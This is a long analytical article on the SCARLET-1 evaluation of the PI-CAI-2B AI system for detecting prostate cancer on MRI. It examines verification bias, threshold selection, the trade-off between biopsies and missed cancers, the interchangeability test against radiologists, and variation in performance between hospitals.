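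The risk after a negative MRI is also unlikely to be the same in all three groups. If radiologists find 90% of cancers and clear 60% of other men, as in the earlier example, the risk after a negative scan is about 7% at PRIME's assumed prevalence, 3% at Stockholm's and 0.7% at IP1-PROSTAGRAM's. By this estimate, the 3% figure is about right for Stockholm. It is too low for PRIME, where it makes little difference, and much too high for IP1-PROSTAGRAM, where it makes the most difference.

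The design of IP1-PROSTAGRAM suggests the same. According to *MRI as a screening tool for prostate cancer*, either a positive MRI or a PSA of at least 3 led to a biopsy in that trial, so the unverified men should mostly have had both a low PSA and a negative scan. The adjustment for PSA should reduce their estimated risk. But the model learned from PI-CAI patients, most of whom had a raised PSA, and may not be reliable for men with a low PSA.

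Neither Hall nor Yesil specifies whether the three published AUCs include the correction. The AUC of 0.84 in IP1-PROSTAGRAM is hard to reconcile with a full 3% risk, which would add seven imputed cancers to the 16 confirmed ones. To reach 0.84 overall, the system would have needed an AUC of about 0.99 for the confirmed cancers, which is implausibly high. Perhaps the adjustment for age and PSA left far fewer than seven imputed cancers, or the published figure is uncorrected. In Stockholm, the system would have needed an AUC of 0.94 for the confirmed cancers, which is high but possible.

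The correction may also lower the AUC too much. If PI-CAI-2B can detect some of the cancers that radiologists miss, men with those cancers will tend to have high scores, and imputing cancers regardless of score will hide that ability. In the Stockholm example, the AUC would be 0.89 rather than 0.86 if the system ranked the 23 missed cancers correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Longer follow-up could partly settle this. The scans in both screening groups are more than six years old, so many of the significant cancers that radiologists missed may have been diagnosed since. Linking the AI scores to cancer registries would show how many of the unbiopsied men were later diagnosed, and whether the system had given them high scores. But some of those cancers would have developed after the scan, and slow-growing cancers could still be undiagnosed.

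## Choosing a threshold, and what it costs in biopsies and missed cancers

The urologist treating the 66-year-old man with a score of 62 must decide whether to offer him a biopsy. His scan would be positive at a threshold of 50 but negative at 70.

In the earlier example of seven men, a threshold of 70 flags only the men who scored 90 and 70. Both have cancer, so nobody has an unnecessary biopsy, meaning one that finds no clinically significant cancer. But the system misses the cancer in the man who scored 40. A threshold of 40 would catch his cancer and also lead to an unnecessary biopsy for the man who scored 60.

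### Four ways to set the threshold

Researchers can set the threshold so that the AI system finds the same share of cancers as radiologists, and then compare false positives. Saha and colleagues did this in the 2024 PI-CAI study and found that the system produced half as many as the radiologists. Researchers can also match the radiologists' false positives and compare the cancers found. UroToday reports that the same system found 6% more cancers on that comparison. The radiologists had already found 89.4% of the cancers, so even a perfect system could have found only about a tenth more.

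Neither method suited SCARLET-1. Verification bias hides most of the cancers that radiologists miss, so Saha and colleagues expected the radiologists' sensitivity at a PI-RADS cut-off of 3 to appear to be almost 100%. To match it, the AI system would need a threshold low enough to flag nearly every known cancer, which would also flag a great many men with no known cancer.

Matching the radiologists' specificity, about 58%, would have caused a different problem, because the study's main measure would then have barely distinguished a strong AI system from a weak one. That measure was the share of men for whom the AI system agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis. At a specificity of 58%, any system wrongly flags 42% of the men without cancer, however good it is. In the protocol's simulation of 1,000 men, a nearly perfect system with an AUC of 0.99 agreed with the diagnosis in only 69.9%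 of cases, and a much weaker one with an AUC of 0.80 agreed in 64.9%.

Saha and colleagues therefore chose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the seven men, the index is 0.67 at a threshold of 70, 0.75 at 40 and 0.50 at 30, so 40 is the best of the three. In the simulation, agreement at the threshold with the highest index rose from 73.2% for the system with an AUC of 0.80 to 95.1% for the system with an AUC of 0.99.

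The remaining option is to fix the sensitivity in advance, regardless of what radiologists achieve. The protocol planned a further analysis at a sensitivity of 90%, but Hall does not report it. For many hospitals this would be the most useful result, because they could start from the share of cancers they are prepared to miss. A simulated system with an AUC of 0.85 had a specificity of 57% at that sensitivity. PI-CAI-2B's AUC of 0.86 in PRIME suggests that its specificity there would be similar.

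### Why Youden's index is a poor guide for clinics

Saha and colleagues advise clinics not to use the study's threshold. They say that Youden's index is not clinically meaningful on its own and that no single threshold suits every hospital.

The problem is easiest to see in numbers of men. Youden's index treats one percentage point of sensitivity as worth one point of specificity. Among 1,000 men with a prevalence of 4%, a point of sensitivity is 0.4 cancers and a point of specificity is 9.6 unnecessary biopsies. A programme that followed the index would therefore accept up to 24 unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer. In general the number is

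(1 − p) / p

where p is the prevalence. At 17% it is 4.9, and at 30% it is 2.3.

Using the index therefore means accepting about ten times as many unnecessary biopsies per extra cancer found in general screening as in ordinary diagnosis. Experts lean towards accepting fewer in screening than in diagnosis, so they recommend the stricter PI-RADS cut-off for screening.

The protocol also doesn't specify which patients the researchers would use to calculate the index. If they used the external groups, they chose the threshold after seeing the diagnoses, which makes the results look slightly better than a hospital could expect. The effect would be largest in IP1-PROSTAGRAM because it had only about 16 cancers.

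Saha and colleagues recommend that each hospital choose a threshold to suit its purpose, its patients and its capacity for follow-up, including staff, funding and scanners. Van den Elsen quotes Henkjan Huisman, who led the research, as saying that the broader role of AI similarly depends on a hospital's expertise, its patients and the quality of its images.

### The published threshold in 1,000 men

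Hall reports a sensitivity of 73 to 76% and a specificity of 88 to 90% at a strict threshold in men with biopsy results. Hall does not say how the researchers set this threshold, but it may well be the Youden threshold. With a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 89% and the protocol's prevalences, agreement with the standard-of-care diagnosis would be 85% in PRIME, 87% in Stockholm and 88% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM. The published figures, at the study's main threshold, were 83%, 88% and 88%.

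The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 men in each setting. The prevalences are the protocol's planning values, not results.

| Assumed prevalence | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Risk of cancer after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (PRIME) | 225 | 75 | 77 | 11% |
| 17% (STHLM3-MRI) | 128 | 42 | 91 | 5% |
| 4% (IP1-PROSTAGRAM) | 30 | 10 | 106 | 1% |

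If every flagged man had a biopsy, three in four biopsies would find clinically significant cancer at a prevalence of 30%, but fewer than one in four at 4%.

The risk of cancer after a negative result, shown in the last column, matters as much as the false alarms. At a prevalence of 30%, a man whom the system cleared would have an 11% risk of significant cancer, compared with the 3% that Saha and colleagues assumed after a radiologist's negative reading. A hospital that let the system decide alone at this threshold would send home too many men with cancer. In general screening, the risk after a negative result would be about 1%, which many programmes would probably accept, especially if they planned to invite the men again.

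These numbers are rough because the sensitivity and specificity come only from men who had a biopsy. Among all men, there would probably be fewer false alarms and more missed cancers.

### Opposite results in the two screening groups

According to Hall, at this strict threshold the AI system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists did in STHLM3-MRI, but it more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

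Hall gives these results as percentages, without the number of men or the radiologists' cut-off. But the percentages are enough for a rough estimate of how the radiologists performed. If the system found 75% of the cancers in Stockholm, and this was 26% more than the radiologists found, they found about 60%. If it flagged 11% of the men without cancer, and this was more than double the radiologists' rate, they flagged fewer than 6%. The same calculation for IP1-PROSTAGRAM gives a very different result:

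| | Share of cancers found | Share of other men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, both groups | about 75% | about 11% |
| Radiologists, STHLM3-MRI | about 60% | under 6% |
| Radiologists, IP1-PROSTAGRAM | about 75% | about 14% |

These estimates assume that the reported ranges apply to both screening groups and that "high-grade" means grade group 2 or higher. If so, the AI system performed similarly in both places. The results differed because the radiologists it was compared with were far stricter in Stockholm than in London.

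The estimates also help to identify the cut-off. In Stockholm, it is very unlikely to have been PI-RADS 3. Men with a score of 3 or more had a biopsy, so at that cut-off the radiologists would have found nearly all the known cancers, and a system that found 75% could not have found more than they did. A cut-off of 4, the one planned for screening in the protocol, fits the estimates much better.

At a cut-off of 4, a cancer in an area with a score of 3 counts as a miss for the radiologist, even though the radiologist marked the area and a biopsy confirmed the cancer. Many of the extra 26% of cancers credited to the AI system were probably of this kind, rather than tumours the radiologists had overlooked.

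The doubling of unnecessary biopsies does not show that the system was worse either. Among 1,000 men with a cancer prevalence of 17%, the estimates imply that the AI system would find 128 cancers and raise 91 false alarms, while the radiologists would find about 101 cancers and raise at most 46 false alarms. The system would therefore find about 27 more cancers but lead to at least 45 more unnecessary biopsies, or a little under two per additional cancer if the number of unnecessary biopsies roughly doubled. That seems a reasonable trade-off. A fairer comparison would raise the system's threshold until it produced as many false alarms as the radiologists, then compare how many cancers each found.

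The difference in prevalence does not explain the divergence, because each percentage compares the AI system with radiologists on the same men, so the number of men with cancer largely cancels out. The type of patient may have played a part, since blood tests had preselected the Stockholm men but not the London men. *Stockholm3-Magnetic Resonance Imaging Population-Based Prostate Cancer Screening Study* gives an age range of 50 to 74 for the Stockholm men, which is similar to the 50 to 69 in London.

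Reading habits are another likely cause. Each trial had its own radiologists, and those in Stockholm may have given scores of 4 and 5 only to areas they were almost sure about. In London, false alarms were enough of a concern that researchers later had three radiologists reread scans in two steps, to see whether this would increase the share of positive results that proved to be cancer (*Diagnostic accuracy of a ‘stage-gated’ approach for reporting prostate screening MRI*).

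Chance could also explain part of the London result. The group had about 16 cancers, of which the system would have found about 12, so finding one more or one fewer would change its total by 8%. If the false alarm rates in the table hold for the whole group, the 19% reduction in unnecessary biopsies would spare about ten men a biopsy.

We can infer little from either result about the men who never had a biopsy. If the AI system had decided who had a biopsy, some of these men would have had one. Some of those biopsies would have been unnecessary, and others would have found cancers that the radiologists missed.

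### Weighing benefits against harms

Unnecessary biopsies that find grade group 1 cancer usually do more harm than other unnecessary biopsies because they lead to surveillance or treatment.

The SCARLET-1 protocol planned to report three benefit-to-harm ratios that reflect this, following *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection*. Suppose that 30 of the 77 false alarms at a prevalence of 30% turned out to be grade group 1 cancer and the other 47 men had no cancer. (The split is invented.) The ratios would then be:

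| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Significant cancers per grade group 1 cancer | 225 / 30 | 7.5 |
| Significant cancers per unnecessary biopsy | 225 / 77 | 2.9 |
| Biopsies correctly avoided per grade group 1 cancer | 623 / 30 | 21 |

The protocol's wording for the middle ratio is confusing because it calls the men without cancer "negative predictions", which would mean the system had cleared them and they would not have had a biopsy. The table uses the more sensible reading.

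The three ratios mean little without the sensitivity, because none of them includes missed cancers. A hospital could improve all three by raising the threshold. At the earlier example's 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the middle ratio would fall from 2.9 to about 1, but the test would find 45 more cancers.

Ratios of this kind can also make a modest change look large. *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency* (Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reported that an AI program improved them by 70%, 79% and 143%. The improvement came from avoiding 28 biopsies among 252 patients. The team included researchers from Lucida Medical, a company that develops such software. Hall reports none of these ratios for SCARLET-1.

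### How a clinic could choose

A clinic can first decide how many unnecessary biopsies it would accept to find one more significant cancer. It then lowers the threshold until finding another such cancer would require more unnecessary biopsies than that.

The protocol's simulated system with an AUC of 0.90 had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 83% at the strict threshold, and 95% and 57% at the lenient one. The table uses this example to show the benefits and harms for 1,000 men if a clinic switched from the strict threshold to the lenient one.

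| Prevalence | Additional cancers found | Additional unnecessary biopsies | Unnecessary biopsies per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 | 182 | 5 |
| 17% | 22 | 216 | 10 |
| 4% | 5 | 250 | 48 |

A clinic that would accept seven unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer should choose the lenient threshold at a prevalence of 30% and the strict one at 17% or 4%. A clinic that would accept 15 should also choose the lenient threshold at 17%. With the full ROC curve, clinics could also consider thresholds between these two.

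The lenient threshold should be judged only by the additional cancers it finds. At a prevalence of 4%, it leads to 413 unnecessary biopsies and finds 38 cancers, or about 11 unnecessary biopsies per cancer. But finding the five additional cancers takes about 48 unnecessary biopsies each.

Accepting seven unnecessary biopsies for one cancer means offering a biopsy to any man whose risk is at least one in eight, or 12.5%. A urologist may find this threshold easier to discuss with a patient, who might prefer a different one. A man who dreads cancer more than a biopsy may want a biopsy at a 5% risk, while a frail man of 80 may not want one at 30%. But a clinic would have to recalibrate PI-CAI-2B's scores on its own patients before reading them as risks.

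Biopsy capacity may determine which threshold a programme uses, whatever balance it would prefer between biopsies and missed cancers. At a prevalence of 4%, the simulated system would send 196 of 1,000 men for a biopsy at the strict threshold and 451 at the lenient one. A programme with only enough urologists and pathologists for 250 biopsies per 1,000 men could not use the lenient threshold.

A clinic could also use two thresholds, so that the AI system decides only the clearest cases and a radiologist reads the rest. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The AI system decided 195 of 400 examinations, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7% in those cases.

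## Whether the AI system matched radiologists

A hospital that has chosen a threshold still needs to know whether the AI system reads scans as well as radiologists do. Saha's group tested this in the 2024 PI-CAI study, and the answer depended on which radiologists they compared the AI with.

### Two comparisons in 2024

In the better-known comparison, 62 radiologists read 400 examinations specifically for the study. They had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI*, a summary of the study, PI-CAI-1 had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists averaged 0.86, a statistically significant difference. (Radiologists can have an AUC because PI-RADS scores also rank men by suspicion.)

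The researchers also compared PI-CAI-1 with the readings that hospital radiologists had made during the men's care. They aimed to show non-inferiority, which means ruling out that the system was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The ASCO Post reports that they could not, but this does not prove that the system was worse than routine readings.

The result of a non-inferiority test depends heavily on the margin chosen. The program Pi had a lower AUC than the radiologists, but *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* called it non-inferior because the researchers had decided to accept a difference of up to 10%.

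PI-CAI-1 outperformed 62 radiologists who read scans for a study, but it did not match radiologists' readings in routine practice. The hospital radiologists worked in multidisciplinary teams and knew the patient's history, which probably made them more accurate than someone reading the same scan for a study. Their readings had also helped determine who had a biopsy, which makes radiologists look more accurate than they are. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. The routine readings are the more relevant comparison for a hospital, since an AI system would replace or support radiologists working under those conditions.

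### Why SCARLET-1 used a different test

Saha and colleagues said they chose not to make non-inferiority the main test again because of verification bias and because hospitals around the world would learn more from a comparison with an average radiologist than from one with the particular radiologists in a trial.

Both reasons are sound, but after the change the main test no longer included the comparison in which PI-CAI-1 had fallen short. The new benchmark came from the 62 study readers, whom the older system had already outperformed. The protocol discloses this and advises caution, because the main result does not show whether PI-CAI-2B is non-inferior to local radiologists' readings.

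The new test is for interchangeability. It uses the AI system's agreement, which is the share of men whose positive or negative result from the system matches their standard-of-care diagnosis.

The system passes if

L > Q − 0.05

where L is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its agreement, and Q is the estimated agreement of a randomly chosen radiologist. The researchers planned to run the test separately in each of the three external groups, with a correction for testing three times.

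"Interchangeable" suggests more than this test can show. If a radiologist and an AI system each classify 80 of 100 men correctly, they may misclassify the same 20 men or two separate groups of 20. In the second case, replacing the radiologist with the system would change the decision for 40 men, although the share of correct decisions would stay at 80%.

### Where the radiologists' 67 percent comes from

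The estimate for radiologists, Q, comes from the 400 examinations in the 2024 reader study. For each one, Saha and colleagues calculated the share of radiologists whose verdict matched the diagnosis. If 18 radiologists read the scan of a man with cancer and 15 of them gave it a PI-RADS score of 3 or more, agreement for that scan was 15/18, or 83%. They then averaged these shares separately for men with and without clinically significant cancer:

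| PI-RADS cut-off | Agreement, 133 men with cancer | Agreement, 267 men without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 89.5% | 58.1% |
| 4 or more | 84.6% | 72.4% |

These are in effect the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity. Because they were right much more often about men with cancer, their overall agreement depends on how many men have it. A third of the 400 men did, which is more than in any of the SCARLET-1 groups, so the researchers adjusted for prevalence:

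Q = p × Q₊ + (1 − p) × Q₋

Here p is the prevalence, Q₊ the agreement for men with cancer and Q₋ the agreement for men without it. For PRIME, with an assumed prevalence of 30% and a cut-off of 3, this gives 0.30 × 89.5 + 0.70 × 58.1 = 67.5%. For the two screening groups, the protocol's figures with a cut-off of 4 are 74.6% for STHLM3-MRI and 73.0% for IP1-PROSTAGRAM.

Hall reports that "unassisted radiologist evaluation" agreed with the diagnosis in 67.4% of cases in PRIME and 72.8% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM. Both figures are within 0.2 percentage points of estimates in the protocol, written more than a year earlier, and are almost certainly those estimates with slightly updated prevalences. If so, the 67.4% describes how 62 radiologists read the scans of 400 men from the Netherlands and Norway, not the scans of the men in PRIME.

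The formula adjusts for the number of cancers but not for how hard the scans are to read. If scans of men without cancer are easier to read in Stockholm than in the 2024 study, radiologists will rule out cancer in more of these men, and the formula will underestimate how well radiologists do there.

### How often radiologists agree with each other

The protocol also included plans to report how often two radiologists agree with each other, to put the main result in context. If 15 of 18 radiologists call a scan positive and three call it negative, 105 of the 153 possible pairs agree that it is positive and three agree that it is negative. The pairwise agreement is therefore 108/153, or 71%.

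Across the 400 examinations there were 64,937 such pairs. Overall agreement was higher at a cut-off of 4 (78.2%) than at a cut-off of 3 (73.4%). Agreement about men with cancer fell slightly, from 88.7% to 86.9%, but agreement about men without it rose from 65.8% to 73.8%. Radiologists often disagree about whether an ambiguous area deserves a score of 2 or 3, but both scores fall below a cut-off of 4, so that disagreement no longer affects the result.

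After the adjustment for prevalence, the protocol's estimates of pairwise agreement are 72.7% for PRIME, 76.0% for STHLM3-MRI and 74.3% for IP1-PROSTAGRAM. Each is higher than the estimated agreement with the diagnosis, because radiologists share many of their errors. If 15 of 18 radiologists flag a harmless area, pairwise agreement among the 18 is still 71%, but only three of them (17%) agree with the diagnosis. Because some benign changes look like cancer to almost every radiologist, a second radiologist corrects fewer mistakes than one might expect.

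### The result

Yesil reports how many men the AI system classified in line with the diagnosis and says that all three results met the threshold set in advance. The table compares these results with the protocol's estimates for radiologists. The confidence intervals are approximate and are based on the formula used in the protocol to justify the sample sizes.

| Group | Radiologists (estimate) | Needed to pass | AI system | 95% interval |
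|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 67.5% | 62.5% | 83.0% (395 of 476) | 79.6 to 86.4% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 74.6% | 69.6% | 87.9% (974 of 1,108) | 86.0 to 89.8% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 73.0% | 68.0% | 87.7% (342 of 390) | 84.4 to 91.0% |

The system passed in every group, with the lower end of the interval at least 16 percentage points above the pass mark. It would have passed even without the 5-point allowance. Saha and colleagues had expected its agreement to be 70 to 80%, but it was higher in all three groups.

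Chance does not explain this. The pass mark does not include the uncertainty in the estimate for radiologists, but even with the upper ends of the confidence intervals for both parts of the formula, the figure for PRIME would be only 71%.

The AI system was right 13 to 16 percentage points more often than the average radiologist, but much of this apparent advantage comes from the way the test works.

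### Different thresholds

Saha and colleagues measured the radiologists in PRIME at a PI-RADS cut-off of 3, which is lenient. They planned to measure the AI system at the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is usually much stricter. When most men don't have cancer, a stricter threshold tends to raise agreement because it avoids many false alarms while missing only a few more cancers.

The simulation in the protocol shows how large this effect can be. At the radiologists' specificity, the simulated system with an AUC of 0.85 had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 57%, almost the same as the average radiologist. It agreed with the diagnosis in 67.0% of cases. At the threshold with the highest Youden's index, the same system agreed in 77.2%. So an AI system as good as the average radiologist would appear about 10 percentage points better in this test.

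The radiologists do better with a stricter threshold too. Using a cut-off of 4 instead of 3 in the formula for PRIME would raise their estimated agreement from 67.5% to 76.1% and shrink the AI system's lead from about 15 percentage points to 7. A cut-off of 4 would also be more consistent, because the radiologists' Youden's index is higher at 4 (0.57) than at 3 (0.48).

The AUC avoids this problem. PI-CAI-2B's AUC in PRIME was 0.86, the same as the average for the 62 radiologists in 2024. The patients were different, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests the system is about as good as the average radiologist.

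### Missed cancers and false alarms count the same

Agreement counts all errors equally. The next table shows the differences this hides, for 1,000 men of whom 300 have clinically significant cancer. The radiologists' figures come from the 2024 reader study. The figures for PI-CAI-2B again assume 75% sensitivity and 89% specificity.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
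| Average radiologist, cut-off of 3 | 32 | 293 | 68% |
| Average radiologist, cut-off of 4 | 46 | 193 | 76% |
| PI-CAI-2B, strict threshold | 75 | 77 | 85% |
| Simulated system with an AUC of 0.75 | 108 | 189 | 70% |
| Clearing every man | 300 | 0 | 70% |

At this threshold, PI-CAI-2B makes fewer than half as many errors as the average radiologist at a cut-off of 3, but it misses more than twice as many cancers. A urologist might well prefer the radiologist. If the test had required the system to match radiologists separately for men with and without cancer, the system would have passed easily for men without cancer and probably failed for men with it. A more lenient threshold could have changed both results.

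The simulated system with an AUC of 0.75 misses more than a third of the cancers and is clearly worse than the average radiologist. But with 476 patients, the lower end of its confidence interval would be about 66%, so it would pass the test in PRIME.

A program that ignored the scans and cleared every man would also pass in all three groups. This follows from a simple calculation that is not in the protocol. At the cancer prevalences used to plan the study, the program would agree with the diagnosis for 70% of the men in PRIME, 83% in STHLM3-MRI and 96% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM, where it would beat PI-CAI-2B by eight percentage points. In a group like PRIME, it would fail only if about a third or more of the men had cancer.

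PI-CAI-2B's AUCs were far above the 0.5 that such a useless program would get, and it found about three-quarters of the cancers in men with biopsy results. These results rule out a useless program, but we would know very little about the system if we knew only that it had passed the interchangeability test.

A measure that corrects for chance agreement would have been harder to score well on. The protocol reports one for its simulated systems, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The system with an AUC of 0.85 had an alpha of 0.33 at the radiologists' specificity and 0.49 at the stricter threshold. A program that cleared everyone in a group like PRIME would have an alpha below zero.

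### Men whose diagnosis came from radiologists

Saha and colleagues already used the stricter cut-off for radiologists in the two screening groups, so the choice of cut-off probably explains less of the gap there, and differences in the patients may explain more.

All the test patients in the 2024 study had a confirmed diagnosis. In SCARLET-1, a third of the men in PRIME and about two-thirds in Stockholm counted as free of cancer because radiologists had found nothing suspicious. Scans that several experts consider clear are presumably among the easiest to read, and both an AI system and another radiologist would clear most of them. But the estimate of 74.6% for Stockholm assumes that a radiologist would wrongly flag 28% of the men without cancer, as the readers did in the 2024 study.

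Defining the diagnosis this way can also understate the AI system's accuracy. If the system detects a cancer that the radiologists missed, and the man never had a biopsy, the study counts the detection as a false positive.

This second effect is small, and the advantage from easy scans could be much larger. The protocol assumes a 3% risk of significant cancer after a negative scan, which implies that about 23 of the unbiopsied men in Stockholm had one. If the system flagged all of them, its true agreement would be about two points higher than the published figure. If it flagged half, the 12 or so correct warnings counted as errors would offset a similar number of missed cancers counted as correct, and the figure would hardly change.

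The interchangeability test is useful here because it keeps these men, who made up most of both screening groups, in the analysis. But the benchmark comes from a group with a different mix of patients. Having a dozen radiologists read a sample of the PRIME and Stockholm scans would have solved this, although it would have taken a lot of their time.

### The trials' own radiologists

Under the protocol, the researchers were also to compare the AI system's accuracy, as a secondary measure, with that of the radiologists who originally read the scans in the three trials. They planned to publish tables showing how often the system's results matched the radiologists' readings. Hall reports only the differences in cancers found and unnecessary biopsies at the strict threshold. These differences favoured the AI system in London and were mixed in Stockholm.

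Hall does not say who the "unassisted" radiologists in that comparison were, but they were probably the trials' own. If the researchers had used the average of the 62 study readers, the radiologists would have had the same sensitivity and specificity in both screening groups, and the two results could hardly have differed so much.

The protocol's counts allow a rough estimate of how often the trials' radiologists agreed with the diagnosis. In Stockholm, 765 of the 1,143 men had a negative scan and no biopsy, so the radiologists' reading matched the diagnosis by definition. At the assumed prevalence, about 194 of the other 378 men had clinically significant cancer. If all of these cancers showed up on the scan, the radiologists would have been right for 959 men, or 84%, at a cut-off of 3. At a cut-off of 4, Hall's percentages suggest that the radiologists had a sensitivity of about 60% and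 a false alarm rate under 6%, which would mean they agreed with the diagnosis at least 88% of the time.

The AI system's agreement in Stockholm was 87.9%. Its apparent 13-point lead over the average radiologist therefore shrinks to about four points, or disappears, when the system is compared with the people who actually read these scans. The same method gives about 86% for the radiologists in IP1-PROSTAGRAM, two points below the AI system's 87.7%.

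Verification bias makes the trials' radiologists look better in this comparison, but missed cancers barely affect agreement, even though they can badly distort sensitivity. Counting 23 missed cancers as errors would lower the radiologists' agreement figure in Stockholm by two points.

For PRIME, by contrast, the protocol's estimate of 67.5% seems reasonable. In that study, 156 men had a negative scan and no biopsy, and about 143 had clinically significant cancer. By the same reasoning, the radiologists were right about 299 of 476 men, or 63%, at a cut-off of 3, and somewhat more if some of the biopsied men had negative scans. The AI system therefore did agree with the diagnosis far more often than the radiologists did at that cut-off. Most of this difference probably reflects the lenient cut-off, which the radiologists used to avoid missing cancers. How the two would compare at a matching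 threshold is unknown.

These estimates depend on the protocol's prevalences and on percentages from a news report, so they could be off by several points. The tables promised in the protocol would give exact numbers. They would also show how often the AI system and the radiologists were wrong about the same men, which matters to a hospital considering using both.

### "Better" and "comparable"

Hall's article opens by suggesting that the AI model "may offer enhanced detection" compared with unassisted radiologists, but its key points describe the system as comparable to radiologists rather than superior. The second description is better. The opening claim seems to rest on the gap in agreement, which is weak evidence of better detection because a system can agree with the diagnosis more often while finding fewer cancers. At the strict threshold, PI-CAI-2B probably finds fewer cancers than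 the average radiologist does at a cut-off of 3. The extra cancers found in Stockholm are some evidence of better detection, but they came with more unnecessary biopsies, and there was no such gain in London.

The results of the 2024 study were exaggerated in a similar way. Radboudumc announced them under the headline "AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists" and wrote that the AI system found cancer more often and "additionally" raised half as many false alarms. The system could not have both advantages at once, because they came from different thresholds. The headline also doesn't fit the comparison with routine practice, in which the system had not even been shown to be non-inferior.

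Radboud has since become more careful. Its November 2026 release, as published by ZorgKrant.nl, says that the AI system in the 2024 study performed as well as radiologists, and that PI-CAI-2B performed as well as an average radiologist. According to Hall, Saha and colleagues claim in the paper only that the system's performance was "comparable to standard-of-care radiology readings". The system scored about 15 points higher than the benchmark, so this modest claim suggests that they did not take the gap at face value either.

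Even so, the release's wording is more precise than the paper's. The paper's phrase "standard-of-care radiology readings" could mean readings by the trials' own radiologists, but the main test instead used an average over 62 radiologists. A hospital whose radiologists are better than that average cannot tell from the result whether the system would match them.

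## How to check performance at a particular hospital

PI-CAI-2B's overall accuracy in a trial is a poor guide to its accuracy at any one hospital. Yesil reports that the AUC was 0.90 or higher at eight of 25 sites (32%) and below 0.80 at seven (28%). Radboud's release, as published by ZorgKrant.nl, has the same percentages and describes the results at the other 40% as average. Saha and colleagues, quoted by Hall, call local validation and monitoring "essential".

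### How much of the spread is chance

An AUC based on few men can be far from the true value by luck alone. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the typical size of this error, the standard error (SE):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (c − 1)(R₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(R₂ − A²)] / (c × n)

A is the AUC, c is the number of men with cancer and n is the number without it. R₁ is the probability that two men with cancer both score higher than one man without it, approximately A / (2 − A). R₂ is the probability that one man with cancer scores higher than two men without it, approximately 2A² / (1 + A). The formula includes both because each man's score is compared with many others, so one unusual score affects all of those comparisons.

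The average city in PRIME contributed 26 men, of whom about eight would have cancer. With a true AUC of 0.86, R₁ is 0.754, R₂ is 0.795 and the top of the fraction is 1.17. Dividing by the 144 possible pairs of one man with cancer and one without, then taking the square root, gives a standard error of 0.09, so a measured AUC of 0.75 at such a site would not be unusual.

The table shows what would happen if the system had the same true AUC, 0.86, at every site and about 30% of men had cancer. It assumes that the measured AUCs follow a bell curve, which is a crude approximation for the smallest sites.

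| Men per site | Men with cancer | Standard error | Sites below 0.80 | Sites at 0.90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 8 | 0.09 | 25% | 33% |
| 45 | 14 | 0.07 | 19% | 28% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.05 | 9% | 19% |
| 200 | 60 | 0.03 | 3% | 11% |

With 26 men per site, chance alone would produce almost exactly the reported 28% and 32%. With 200 men per site, chance would produce far fewer extreme results, so most of the reported differences would be real.

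So it matters which sites these were, but neither Yesil nor the release identifies them. All 25 could be external, because the external groups came from 20 cities and a city can have several hospitals. They could also be the 26 cities that supplied the training and internal test data, minus one with too few cancers to analyse. In that case the sites would be larger, since the 1,000 internal test examinations from the newer collection average about 45 per city, and those from the PI-CAI centres far more. Most of the hospitals would also have supplied training data, and the differences between hospitals that supplied none might be even greater.

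The size of the real differences depends on the answer. The reported percentages fit a bell curve with a mean of about 0.86 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. This spread combines real differences with chance, and their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the true AUCs is

√(0.095² − SE²)

This gives a standard deviation in true AUC between hospitals of 0.03 for sites with 26 men, 0.07 for sites with 45 and 0.08 for sites with 100. A standard deviation of 0.03 would give a hospital little reason for concern. At 0.07, about one hospital in six would have a true AUC below 0.79. These estimates are rough because there are only 25 sites, so a single site moves each percentage by four points.

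The same reasoning applies if a hospital has already tested the system on 45 men and measured a disappointing AUC of 0.75. About half of the variance between sites of that size would be due to chance, so the best guess for the hospital's true AUC is about 0.81, halfway between its own result and the average. The hospital has some reason for concern, but it should test more men before rejecting the system.

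### Image quality

Yesil reports an AUC of 0.88 on optimal images and 0.78 on degraded ones. If the scores of men with and without cancer follow two bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to specificities of about 65% and 42% at a sensitivity of 90%. (The same assumption gives 57% for an AUC of 0.85, which matches the simulation in the SCARLET-1 protocol.) Among 1,000 men, 300 of them with cancer, the system would raise about 245 false alarms on optimal images and about 400 on degraded ones, while finding the same number of cancers.

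Image quality, which Yesil calls "the decisive factor" in the differences between sites, probably matters a great deal but cannot explain all of them. Eight sites had an AUC of at least 0.90, above the average for optimal images. Even if half the hospitals had only optimal images and the other half only degraded ones, the resulting standard deviation would be 0.05, which would account for just over a quarter of the total variance. The rest must come from chance, the patients, the scanners and how each hospital reached its diagnoses.

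Hospitals with poor images may also differ in their patients or in the skill of their radiologists, and either could affect the measured AUC. Scanning the same men at two hospitals removes part of this problem. In *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024) tested a different AI model on pairs of scans, one from an outside hospital and one from their own. They called its performance on the outside scans "modest". Better diffusion-weighted images multiplied the odds that the model would detect a lesion by 1.53, which would raise a 50% chance of detection to about 60%.

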